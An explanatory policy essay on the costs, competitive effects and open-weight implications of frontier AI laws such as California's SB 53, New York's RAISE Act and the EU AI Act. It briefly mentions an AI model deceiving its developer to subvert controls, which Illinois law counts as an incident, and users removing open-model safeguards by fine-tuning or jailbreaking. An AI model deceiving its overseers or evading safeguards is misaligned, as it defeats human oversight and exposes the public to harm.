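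### Delay and uncertainty

A rule that delays a release can cost a developer far more than one that requires paperwork. The EU Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. This causes no delay if the developer finishes its own tests in the same four weeks. But if the evaluation postpones the release of a model that would earn $1 billion a year by the full four weeks, it delays about $77 million of income, more than a thousand times the assumed cost of 333 hours of reporting. Society loses less, because customers can keep using an older model or a rival's. The three state laws avoid the problem almost entirely, since they let a developer publish its transparency report on the day of release.

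Uncertainty is harder to avoid, and it can last for years. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in March 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But Congress left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which companies and incidents the law covers. CISA proposed definitions in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for final ones and moved the target to May 2026. Companies therefore could not be sure for more than three and a half years what they would have to report.

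In its 2024 proposal, CISA put the total cost at $2.6 billion over 11 years, with industry paying $1.4 billion and the federal government the rest. It expected the rule to affect about 316,000 organisations, which would file about 210,000 reports. Industry would therefore pay only about $400 a year per organisation, but about $6,700 per report. CISA expected the largest costs to come from learning the rule and preserving data, rather than from filing reports. These amounts don't apply directly to AI laws, which cover far fewer companies, and investigating why a model misbehaved may be harder than tracing a break-in. But for a developer that rarely has an incident, most of the burden will probably also come from being ready to report.

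The state AI laws avoid CIRCIA's worst problem, because legislators wrote the definition of an incident into the statutes. Illinois, for example, counts deaths or injuries that follow from the theft of a model or the loss of control over it, which are easy to recognise. It also counts a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Engineers could argue for weeks about whether a strange log file meets that description, but the developer must report within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. A cautious company will report doubtful cases, which takes up the state's time as well as its own. National Law Review advises New York developers to record why an event does not qualify.

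Developers also can't be sure the state laws will survive. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned that the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

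Congress could also replace the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would create a federal transparency framework similar to California's and block state laws on AI development for three years. It would also go further than Illinois's law by having licensed auditors judge whether a developer's precautions are adequate, not just whether it follows its own framework. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats would strongly oppose the draft and that Republican leaders were also sceptical. Companies still have to prepare for the state deadlines, and some of that work will be wasted if a court or Congress removes the laws.

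### Three sets of rules for one model

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said it created "a unified benchmark" with California, in a statement carried by EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. The legal commentary in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* instead describes "another unique state standard". The cost depends on how much of the work for one state a developer can use again in the next. If that share is r, complying in n states costs

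C × [1 + (n − 1)(1 − r)]

where C is the cost of complying in one. With r at 90%, three states cost 1.2 times as much as one, and even fifty would cost only 5.9 times as much. With r at 50%, three states cost twice as much as one, and fifty cost more than 25 times as much.

r is probably high for the most expensive documents. RAISE requires a more detailed framework than SB 53, so a developer can write one that meets New York's requirements and use it in California too. Many developers already publish a system card with a new model, and Illinois accepts it as a transparency report if it contains the required items. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day limit.

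The duplication is in the filings. A large developer will send 12 summaries of internal use a year, one per quarter to each of three states, and will renew its registration every year in Illinois but every two years in New York. A single serious incident could require reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, New York's new AI office, and both the emergency agency and the Attorney General in Illinois. If the model is also deployed in Europe, the European AI Office may require one too. A false statement on a company's website might breach all three state laws, with a combined maximum penalty of $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a later one.

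Winter and Bullock accept that unharmonised state laws would impose significant costs. They think state transparency rules are a decent substitute for a federal one, but they would leave confidential reporting to the federal government, partly because states lack the capacity to handle sensitive information securely. All three states have taken some steps to limit duplication. California and Illinois bar their cities from adding their own rules for frontier models. All three laws also provide for accepting compliance with equivalent federal requirements, although Illinois requires the federal regime to include independent audits. Congress could therefore remove much of the duplication by passing a law that the states recognise as equivalent, without taking away their power to legislate.

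### What developers were doing already

Supporters of these laws can reasonably answer most complaints about cost by pointing out that the leading developers wrote safety frameworks before anyone required them to. Winter and Bullock say the state laws essentially require documents similar to those companies were already producing voluntarily. For those companies, much of F and a predates the law.

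A voluntary framework becomes more expensive once it is binding. Under the state laws, a company can be fined for breaking a promise it could once have abandoned without legal penalty, so lawyers have to check each sentence and staff have to keep evidence that the company did what it wrote. National Law Review advises developers to make someone responsible for every commitment and to keep records of how risk assessments influenced decisions. New York also requires companies to publicly explain any material change to the framework within 30 days. Registration, quarterly filings and audits add further costs.

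The reply is also weakest if the risks prove small, which is the case that matters most for a low-regret claim. Companies write frameworks voluntarily while they, their customers or their critics believe that the risks may be serious. Without that belief, many companies would probably stop, but the law would require them to continue. As the voluntary baseline fell towards zero, nearly the whole cost of the frameworks, reports and audits would become a cost of the law. The paperwork would still cost little relative to a large developer's revenue, even at ten times the Commerce Department's estimate, but nobody yet knows whether that is true of the audits.

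## Whether safety rules protect large incumbents

A cost that a large developer hardly notices may be a serious burden for a smaller rival. Critics say this difference protects the companies that lawmakers wanted to restrain, and they fear it will lead to entrenchment, a lasting gain in the market position of established firms.

Entrenchment is the part of a large firm's lead that would fade if lawmakers repealed a rule. It differs from regulatory capture, in which firms shape rules for their own gain, and each can happen without the other. Companies that talk a legislature out of acting may have captured it, but no rule exists to entrench them. A law that officials write against a dominant firm can also strengthen that firm by accident. Entrenchment differs from economies of scale too. A developer with a billion users can spread the cost of a training run over more users than a start-up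 can, and it would have this advantage even in a country with no AI laws.

The argument that safety rules entrench large firms has four premises:

1. Most of the cost of complying is fixed, so it does not grow with a company's sales.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue.
3. Some small firms therefore never start, close down, or sell themselves to larger ones.
4. The market becomes more concentrated and stays that way.

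Fixed costs take a larger share of revenue from small firms than from large ones. If a rule costs every company $1 million a year, a firm with revenue of $20 million pays 5% of its revenue, and a firm with revenue of $20 billion pays 0.005%. If both normally keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the small firm loses half its profit and the large one loses 0.05%. The large firm may even come out ahead. If the small firm closes and a tenth of its sales go to the large one, at a gross margin of 50%, the large firm recovers its $1 million. This is why people become suspicious when big companies ask for regulation.

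### What happened under Europe's privacy law

Most of the evidence for the other premises comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a European Union privacy law that restricts how organisations collect, store and share personal data. Regulators can fine violators up to 4% of their worldwide revenue. The EU passed the law in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, so economists can compare firms' behaviour before and after.

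The costs of compliance were only partly fixed. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) cite survey estimates of $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. A large firm paid about forty times as much, but it may well have several hundred times the revenue. Demirer and colleagues also used seven years of records from a cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American ones. Two years after enforcement began, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the American group. From such changes, they estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. Total production costs rose by only about 0.6% for software companies and 0.1% for manufacturers, because data is a small share of most firms' costs. These estimates leave out fixed costs, on which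 the entrenchment argument mostly relies, but they suggest that even costs that vary with use can fall harder on small firms.

The most dramatic evidence that the law deterred newcomers comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. In its model, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed a fixed development cost. The GDPR raises that cost and lowers revenue, so developers drop the apps they expect to earn least. Since nobody can predict well which apps will succeed, some of these would have become popular. The data seemed to fit the model. About a third of existing apps disappeared when the law took effect, and launches of new ones fell by 47%, while the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell almost as steeply. Janßen and colleagues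 estimated that, in the long run, consumers would lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, argued that Google had caused much of the fall. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to support recent versions of Android, then removed outdated ones in its store's first big clear-out in ten years. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers had to obey the same law, had no comparable drop. This seriously weakens the claim about exits. It weakens the claim about launches less, because deleting old apps doesn't stop anyone from making new ones, although Google was also reviewing submissions more strictly.

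When Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German app developers in 2019, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already built. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the effect. Even so, these answers do not easily explain the loss of a third of all apps.

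Investors became more cautious too. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after enforcement began. Monthly deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the US, and deals in a company's first funding round fell by 18%. Deals for companies up to three years old fell by 30%, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a release from INFORMS, which published the full study.

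These percentages measure a gap between two regions, which can exaggerate the loss. If an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the EU loses a deal and the US gains one, so the gap widens by two deals although the total is unchanged. Later work by the same three economists and Mario Leccese, summarised in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), also narrows the finding. Across almost 98,000 deals, those in the EU led by American investors fell by 21% relative to US deals, but deals by EU investors did not fall by a statistically significant amount, whereas the earlier work had found a 12% fall even among investors from the start-up's own country. The fall in American investment also eased over time, as more American investors joined deals led by Europeans. So the GDPR seems to have deterred distant investors more than it reduced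 funding for European start-ups in general.

The best evidence that large firms gained, and not only that small firms became fewer, is *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022), which covers the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, hosting and social media tools. During 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site's pages contacted. One week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites' use of suppliers had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share.

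By the end of 2018, both figures had returned to their old levels. Only advertising, the category regulators scrutinised most, still differed, with 6% fewer ties and 6.3% more concentration than before the law. The rebound is difficult to interpret because websites had been adding suppliers for years, so growth unrelated to the law may have hidden a lasting effect, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to separate the two. Enforcement was also weak. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have relaxed once they saw violators go unpunished.

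The websites' behaviour also suggests a route to market concentration that the four premises leave out. A small supplier could stay within its compliance budget and still lose business because its customers thought a big-name supplier was legally safer.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, concludes from the wider literature that the GDPR harmed small firms more than large ones and increased concentration among data suppliers, but he finds the evidence on innovation more mixed. Regulators did eventually fine large firms. By September 2022, a public tracker listed 1,279 fines totaling €2 billion, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google.

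### From websites to frontier models

The GDPR evidence makes entrenchment plausible for AI, but its estimates don't apply to the frontier laws. The GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, while the frontier laws apply to a handful. The GDPR also restricts the use of personal data, which many businesses depend on, whereas a transparency rule lets a developer train any model if it publishes how it handles the risks. A website that broke the GDPR risked a fine of a percentage of its worldwide revenue, and Johnson and colleagues suspect this is why sites with few EU visitors cut more suppliers than sites with many. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so large companies have much less to fear.

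Frontier AI also has entry barriers far higher than any compliance bill so far. A start-up planning a $100 million training run would spend less than 1% of that sum on a year of federal-style reporting, even at the higher figure of $670,000. The need for chips, electricity and experienced researchers is much more likely to keep it out. The rule could still do harm, since a small extra cost can matter to a company already short of money. But we should expect a reporting rule to make an already concentrated market only slightly more concentrated.

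### Exempting small developers

Supporters of the frontier laws reply more directly that the laws exempt small firms. In California, the company with $20 million in revenue from the example above would not have to write a safety framework or send quarterly summaries. The fixed cost is therefore close to zero for most start-ups, and the original argument fails. The remaining question is whether lawmakers can keep the thresholds high and still cover the models they are worried about.

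SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to new models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. Three months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading American models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

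6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training V3 therefore cost about one-eighteenth of the bill's cost threshold and used about one-thirtieth of its computing threshold. V3 would also fall below the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The $5.6 million leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of chips, so building V3 from nothing would have cost more. But SB 1047 also counted only the computing cost of training, so the comparison is fair.

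The bill would not have covered a serious challenger, which is reassuring for anyone worried about entrenchment but a reason to lower the threshold for anyone worried about dangerous models. Newsom had similarly warned in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. Yet to cover V3, lawmakers would have had to set the cost threshold below $6 million, an amount that many start-ups can raise. If training keeps getting cheaper, a threshold that is lowered to keep covering equally capable models will apply to more and more small firms.

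A revenue threshold avoids part of this problem, since training an efficient model does not by itself make a company large under the law. But a small company with a dangerous model is then exempt from most of the duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Newsom asked for advice around the time of the veto, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and recommends ways to revise them as technology changes, including replacing the measure altogether. Such revisions are sensible, but they mean that an investor in a company just below the threshold can't be sure the company will stay below it.

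Exempt companies can still bear some of the burden indirectly. Contract terms may affect them more than higher prices, since a large developer could recover its reporting costs with an increase that few customers would notice. A developer that has 72 hours to report an incident might require its business customers to tell it about problems within 24 hours and to keep detailed logs. Unlike a bank, a start-up with ten employees doesn't have staff for this work. Jia made a related point about the GDPR in the INFORMS release: young companies often rely on large platforms' compliance strategies, which can raise their own costs.

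Customers might also treat a framework or an audit as a sign of quality and avoid exempt developers that have neither, much as websites dropped small suppliers in 2018. It is too early to tell whether the AI laws are having this effect. New duties also help small firms somewhat by creating new business. Websites' use of privacy compliance suppliers more than doubled during 2018, and small firms that test or audit AI models could gain in the same way.

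### Who wants the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described his fear of where AI might lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a week later that the company had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

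The exemption is a good answer to the concern about start-ups, but it doesn't address the narrower charge that SB 53 helps Anthropic against its large rivals. Anthropic had published a safety framework long before SB 53, so the law probably cost it less than it cost any large rival with weaker practices. The law also made it harder for those rivals to save money by doing less. A company can benefit from this and still sincerely believe that the law is necessary. A selfish motive also wouldn't show that the law is bad, just as Sacks's background as a start-up investor doesn't show that he is wrong about start-ups.

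Research on AI lobbying suggests that capture more often works against regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The experts mainly worried that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others. The interviews record the opinions of a small group and don't measure influence, but OpenAI's conduct in 2023 is consistent with these opinions. That May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In June, Time reported that OpenAI had privately lobbied EU officials to make the AI Act less burdensome for the company.

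Measures that burden nobody can also make regulatory capture easier. Fist and colleagues want the US government's AI testing centre to place staff inside frontier companies and to sign contracts that support safety work there, for instance by subsidising computing power for researchers who try to make models behave as intended. Officials would learn a great deal from this, but those who rely on a company for information, and perhaps later for a job, may come to share its view of which risks are acceptable. A subsidy that only frontier companies can get also gives them an advantage over smaller rivals, even if it pays for useful research. Fist and colleagues also want the centre to consult outside evaluators and take advice publicly, which would help. Opening the contracts to smaller developers and universities would help further.

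### Disclosure compared with licensing

The fear of entrenchment is much better founded for licensing than for disclosure. Under the kind of licence that Winter and Bullock reject, which they compare to American drug approval, a company could develop only systems that had already been proven safe. A start-up would have to pay its staff while it waited for permission, with nothing to sell. If it spent $3 million a month, a year's delay would cost $36 million, more than fifty times the $670,000 estimate for reporting. An established firm could live on income from its existing products, and it wouldn't face competition from a newcomer while the agency reviewed the newcomer's application. Licensing also gives officials more discretion than disclosure, which doesn't require their approval, so companies have more to gain by influencing them.

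Licensing could still be the better choice if severe risk is likely enough, as in the earlier worked example. But society would bear the large harm to competition even if the danger never appeared.

Disclosure might help newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that transparency can advance competition, partly because customers make better decisions when they know more about what they are buying. Publication can also spread technical knowledge, since a start-up can learn from a detailed paper what it would otherwise have to find out through expensive experiments. Fist and colleagues recall that OpenAI published detailed information on the design, training and data of GPT-3 in 2020, and they want companies to return to that openness.

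But the state laws do not require anything like this. A published safety framework may save a start-up some work writing its own, but it won't help it build a better model. The start-up gains nothing from confidential reports to a government office.

Audits could affect competition more than either kind of report. There may be few qualified auditors when the Illinois audit duty begins in 2028. If the biggest companies book them first, a developer that has just passed the revenue threshold could struggle to find one. But without an audit it would risk a fine and could keep operating, and it would probably have enough revenue to outbid another company for an auditor.

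## Effects on open-weight models

Open-weight models give small companies an alternative to buying access from the largest developers. A rule that discourages the release of open-weight models could therefore strengthen those developers, even if it exempts every start-up. Critics call this discouragement a chilling effect, meaning that people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal or commercial consequences.

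A chilling effect differs from the deterrence that lawmakers intend. Suppose a law forbids the release of models that could help someone make a biological weapon. The law works as intended if a developer shelves a model because it failed a test for this ability. It has a chilling effect if the developer shelves a harmless model because its lawyers can't predict how a court would read the test results. Outsiders can rarely tell the two cases apart, because they see only that no model was released.

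Open releases are easy to chill because the developer collects so little of their value. It will go ahead only if its own gain, B, exceeds the legal loss it expects:

B > q × L

where q is the chance of a penalty or lawsuit, as the developer sees it, and L is what that would cost. Suppose L is $10 million. A company that expects to earn $100 million from a model on its own servers will release it whatever q is. A university laboratory that expects $50,000 worth of grants and reputation from publishing weights will stop once q is above 0.5%, even if thousands of businesses would have used the model. If AI turns out to be mostly harmless, society loses the value of every such release and gets nothing in return.

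### Rules written for hosted models

Most proposals for controlling AI assume a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers. The developer can log requests, block abusive customers, quickly fix a faulty safeguard or switch the model off. People who download an open-weight model run their own copies, and the developer usually doesn't know who they are. Nobody can recall the model, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out in its review of how several governments treat open weights. Users can also get round the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or by jailbreaking it (writing prompts that make it ignore the safeguards).

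A duty that is easy for a host to meet may be impossible for an open-weight developer. The developer can't shut down copies that other people run, and it can report only the incidents it hears about. A duty to prevent misuse is even harder to meet, because the developer would have to anticipate what other people will do to the model after release. A law that requires something only a host can do would forbid open weights in practice, even if it doesn't mention them.

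### SB 1047 and the copies nobody controls

California's legislators faced this problem in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill covering the most expensive AI models. Early drafts required developers to be able to shut down a covered model promptly unless it qualified for an exemption. To qualify, the developer at first had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications, according to the Legislature's marked-up text. An amendment softened this to "provide reasonable assurance". Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

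Open-source developers objected that nobody could give such an assurance about a model that strangers would modify, and that nobody could switch off copies on other people's computers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on models that might disappear. She also thought it unfair to hold the original developer responsible for misuse it could not predict, and warned that academics would suffer if companies stopped sharing models.

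The bill's final text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), largely resolves the first objection. A "full shutdown" covered only training and the copies the developer controlled, so it would not have applied to a model on someone else's computer.

The amendments also made anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, responsible as the developer of a new covered model. The computing limit is about nine times what DeepSeek V3's final training run used, so very few people would have qualified. The version that Foley & Lardner (2024) described in July had used the computing limit alone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that people who spent less than the bill's limits on training and fine-tuning had no duties under it unless they rented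 out very large computing clusters. This is a good reply to academics and small companies who feared being regulated themselves, but it doesn't help them if the company that makes their base model decides not to publish it.

A large company would still have had reasons to hesitate. Before release, it had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It also had to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that derivatives' actions could be traced, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers could be liable for harm from models "they directly control",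 but these duties of care were not limited to such models. Reasonable care is a familiar standard that doesn't demand perfect foresight, but no court had applied it to a model that a stranger had retrained.

The definition of a derivative added to the uncertainty. Read literally, it included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. It therefore excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed for less, which was the case people worried about most. This was probably a drafting mistake, since another clause required developers to test for the risks of modification after training. But a developer deciding whether to publish its weights would have had to guess how a court would read the definition.

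In his veto message, Newsom (2024) worried about small but dangerous models and objected that the bill ignored how people would use a system and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large one. He did not mention open models, so the veto is not evidence that the open-source critics were right. Because the bill never took effect, nobody could observe its effect on releases.

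### Lighter rules in California and Europe

SB 53, the law California passed a year later, has no exemption for open models and hardly needs one, because it imposes no shutdown duty and does not make developers responsible for what others do with their models. The framework must explain how the developer secures its unreleased weights, so releasing a model's weights is not a security failure. A developer that releases weights must publish the same transparency report as one that hosts its model, and if it is large, the same framework. It may find it awkward to describe safeguards that users can remove, but the law lets it disclose that they are removable and release the model anyway. SB 53 shows that lawmakers can regulate frontier developers without the provisions that open-source critics feared most.

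The EU AI Act exempts open models from only some duties. Developers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on a general-purpose model if they release it under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The licence must let people use, modify and share the model, so a licence that bans commercial use does not qualify. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, developers who charge for access do not qualify either.

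The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. The most capable open models are therefore not exempt from the expensive duties, including one to track and report serious incidents, even though their developers can't see most of the copies. The rules are lighter for people who modify models. Under the same guidelines, they normally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training computation, and then only for their own changes. Ordinary fine-tuning falls below this threshold, which is close to SB 1047's ratio (3 × 10^25 is 30% of 10^26).

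### Looking for releases that never happened

Meta is the clearest case of a developer blaming regulation for withholding models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". When it released Llama 3.2 that September, it denied people and companies based in the EU a licence to use the image-reading models, but the text-only versions remained available there.

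The absence of some Meta models from Europe is evidence that legal uncertainty can keep an open model out of a region, but the uncertainty was mainly about the GDPR. Meta had been arguing with European regulators over whether it could train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. If the GDPR forbade that training, the missing models reflect the law working as intended, and only Meta's caution about lawful training counts as a chilling effect. Meta was also lobbying for clearer rules at the time and had an interest in publicizing the harm from legal uncertainty.

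The Chinese technology company Tencent has excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea from the licences of several of its open Hunyuan models. Tencent probably did this out of legal caution, but the licence terms alone don't show whether the reason was AI, privacy or copyright law.

Other missing or late releases have different causes. OpenAI twice postponed its open-weight gpt-oss models in the summer of 2025, the second time for further safety tests that no law required. Altman said that the company could not pull the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released the models on August 5, three days after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. Leading laboratories also keep their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation (training a smaller model to copy a stronger one), according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's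 Open AI Models*. These companies sell access to their models, so they would have a reason to keep the weights private even without any AI law.

China may soon supply a stronger example. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam reports on draft rules that could require approval before companies transfer certain advanced models abroad. The technical criteria include training above 10^26 operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Developers could still serve foreign customers through websites and other online services, but they might need permission to publish the weights. The rules would intentionally deter the release of models they cover, and the chilling effect would be on developers who aren't sure whether their models qualify. The draft is open for comment until November 15,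 2026. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now.

No developer appears to have cited a frontier transparency law as its reason for cancelling an open release. That is weak evidence that these laws have no effect on releases, because companies seldom announce models they decide not to publish, and the laws are new. A better test would compare the release decisions of developers just above and just below a legal threshold, before and after the law took effect. But so few developers are near the American thresholds that such a study might never have enough cases. On present evidence, privacy law has kept some open models out of Europe, but the claim that AI transparency rules do the same is still a prediction.

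### What an open model adds to the danger

Whether a lost release is a loss at all depends on how dangerous the model would have been. The usual way to judge this is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks, existing open models and hosted ones. In symbols,

marginal risk = E[harm | release] − E[harm | no release]

where E is the expected amount of harm. Both terms must include the defences that exist in that situation. If a model explains how to culture a bacterium but any library book does too, the explanation adds almost nothing. If the model can also find the reader's mistakes and correct them, the book is no longer a fair baseline.

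SB 1047 contained a partial version of this test. The bill excluded harm from information that a model produced if an ordinary person could reasonably get that information elsewhere. But the exception applied only to information, so it would not have covered a cyberattack that a model carried out by itself.

OpenAI's 2025 paper *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* shows how a developer can apply the test before release. OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The result was still weaker than o3, its hosted model, which the company had rated below its "High" danger level. At most, it added slightly to the biological capability already available in other open models. OpenAI was testing its own product, and a better-funded attacker could go further. But the experiment covered the kind of modified model an attacker would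 use, which ordinary safety tests leave out.

The test also doesn't limit the total risk from successive releases. Suppose a government accepts any model that raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by less than 0.5 percentage points, and ten developers release models one after another, each adding 0.3 points. Every model passes, but together they add three points. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, and developers can't recall the weights once they are public.

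### A gap of a few months

A comparison between open-weight and hosted models depends on how far the open ones lag behind. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at about three months on its index of general capability. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave a range of four to eight months in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

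Both estimates predate Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot announced it on July 16, 2026, and released the weights eleven days later. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that independent measures put it within one generation of the American frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* adds that even sceptical observers rated it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026. That rating implies a lag of roughly four to six months, in line with the British range.

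Opponents of restrictions cite the small gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities to argue that holding back open models achieves little. In a Knight First Amendment Institute essay replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan say the gap is "at most a few months". They argue that if restriction gains only that much time, governments should focus on resilience by securing hospitals and power grids against hacking and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whatever tools an attacker uses.

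People who worry about open models draw the opposite conclusion from the same three-month gap. If a hosted model becomes able to help with a biological attack, its developer can refuse such requests and watch for customers who persist. A few months later, people could be using an open model with the same ability after removing its refusals. In capability available without safeguards, open models may therefore be much less than three months behind hosted ones, or even ahead. A few months can also matter if defenders use them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that testing before deployment could give defenders more time.

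### Who has to accept the sacrifice

Narayanan and Kapoor's deeper objection is that a government owes the people it restricts an especially good explanation when a policy is costly and the costs fall unevenly. They make this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, and their example is restricting open releases. A government would have to convince the people and companies who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

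Some critics doubt that forecasts can justify restricting access to open-weight models. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Someone who loses access to a useful model could fairly ask which of these estimates justified the restriction.

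The Knight essay adds that such a restriction burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and takes effect before any harm has appeared. Kapoor and Narayanan compare it to the US government's attempt to limit encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials eventually rolled back those limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example shows that fear of misuse can lead governments to underrate a technology's benefits. It is less useful for judging a tool that might enable mass killing, because encryption can hide a crime but doesn't teach anyone how to commit it.

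The best argument for restricting release is that publishing weights also imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. If a government delays a release by six months and the model proves safe, users lose six months of benefits. If it allows the release and the model proves dangerous, it cannot recall the weights. Potential victims could reasonably reject the belief that the model is safe, just as users could reasonably reject the belief that it is dangerous. Release can be the option with the largest possible regret even when it is the better choice on average.

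But this argument supports a delay for testing much better than a permanent restriction, because a model that stays closed for ever also costs its users the benefits for ever. A test is worth the delay when

p × k × H > c × t

where p is the chance that the model is dangerous, k is the chance that the test detects this, H is the harm it would do, c is the benefit lost per month, and t is the delay in months. Suppose a two-month delay costs the public $50 million a month and the test catches half of dangerous models. If H is $500 million, testing pays only when p is above 40%. If H is $50 billion, it pays when p is above 0.4%. People who disagree about open models are often disagreeing about H, and no measurement of the capability gap will tell them what it is.

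### The letter of July 2026

This dispute became a public fight after Kimi K3 appeared. A week later, on July 24, 2026, a group of companies led by Nvidia and Microsoft published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They argued that open models widen access, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to fund shared datasets and computing power for researchers. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect.

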